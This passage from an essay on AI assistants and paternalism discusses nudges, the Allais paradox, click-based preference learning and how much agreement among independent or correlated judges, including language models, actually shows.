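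Like Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the calculation gives no value to people running their own lives. It also assumes that, on the night, the person knows nothing the assistant doesn't, such as whether their knee hurts. Suppose being steered makes an evening worth 0.1 less to the person. Leaving them alone is then best when m is between about 0.44 and 0.76. The record of their evenings contains no evidence for 0.1 over 0.01 or 1, so somebody has to decide how much weight their independence deserves.

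Supporters of nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, often reply that nudges only help people avoid what they themselves would call mistakes. This is convincing when someone has asked a friend to hide their cigarettes, but less so for the Allais choices. A nudge towards the axiom would suit the 32 people who accepted the argument for it, but not the 17 who made the Allais choices, read that argument and made them again. Allais's argument won over almost as many people as Savage's did, so the same defence would support a nudge away from the axiom.

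Treating every choice as a preference avoids paternalism but can harm people. Gorman and Armstrong discuss an experiment in which researchers compared clicks on links with people's own ratings. Some people clicked more because they could not find the information they wanted. A system that counted each click as a sign of satisfaction would learn to make the information harder to find, which few users would want.

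Such a system is also not neutral, because it benefits whoever is best at exploiting lapses. An assistant can avoid much of this harm without overruling anyone if it corrects false beliefs, makes choices easy to undo and asks before acting on a guess. These measures are least effective against temptations that people fully understand and have not asked for help resisting. In those cases, an assistant will sometimes let people down if it holds back and misjudge them if it interferes.

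### What agreement would establish

Suppose that people from many cultures called the same action a mistake, whether researchers asked them to choose, set a price, rate an argument or look back a year later. That judgment could hardly come from just one company's raters or one way of asking. An assistant would have good reason to expect its next user to agree, and a developer could defend the judgment to people with very different values.

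How much more the agreement would show depends on whether the judges were independent. Suppose there is a fact about whether the action was a mistake, each judge has a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If five independent judges agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four of them copy the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Language models trained on much the same text are closer to copies than to independent judges, so agreement between five of them is far weaker evidence than it seems. People can copy one another too, through schools, religions and advertising.

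Even independent judges can share a misconception. Their agreement that an action was a mistake would also not give anyone permission to prevent it. Most people would agree that a friend should not have gone back to an unreliable partner, but many would also say it was the friend's decision.

Disagreement is also less damaging when an assistant serves each person separately. If one person thinks a guaranteed million is worth paying extra for and another does not, both can be right about their own choices, and the assistant would not need a shared verdict on A and D. It would need one if a single rule had to cover both people, as when a pension scheme chooses a default investment for all its members.
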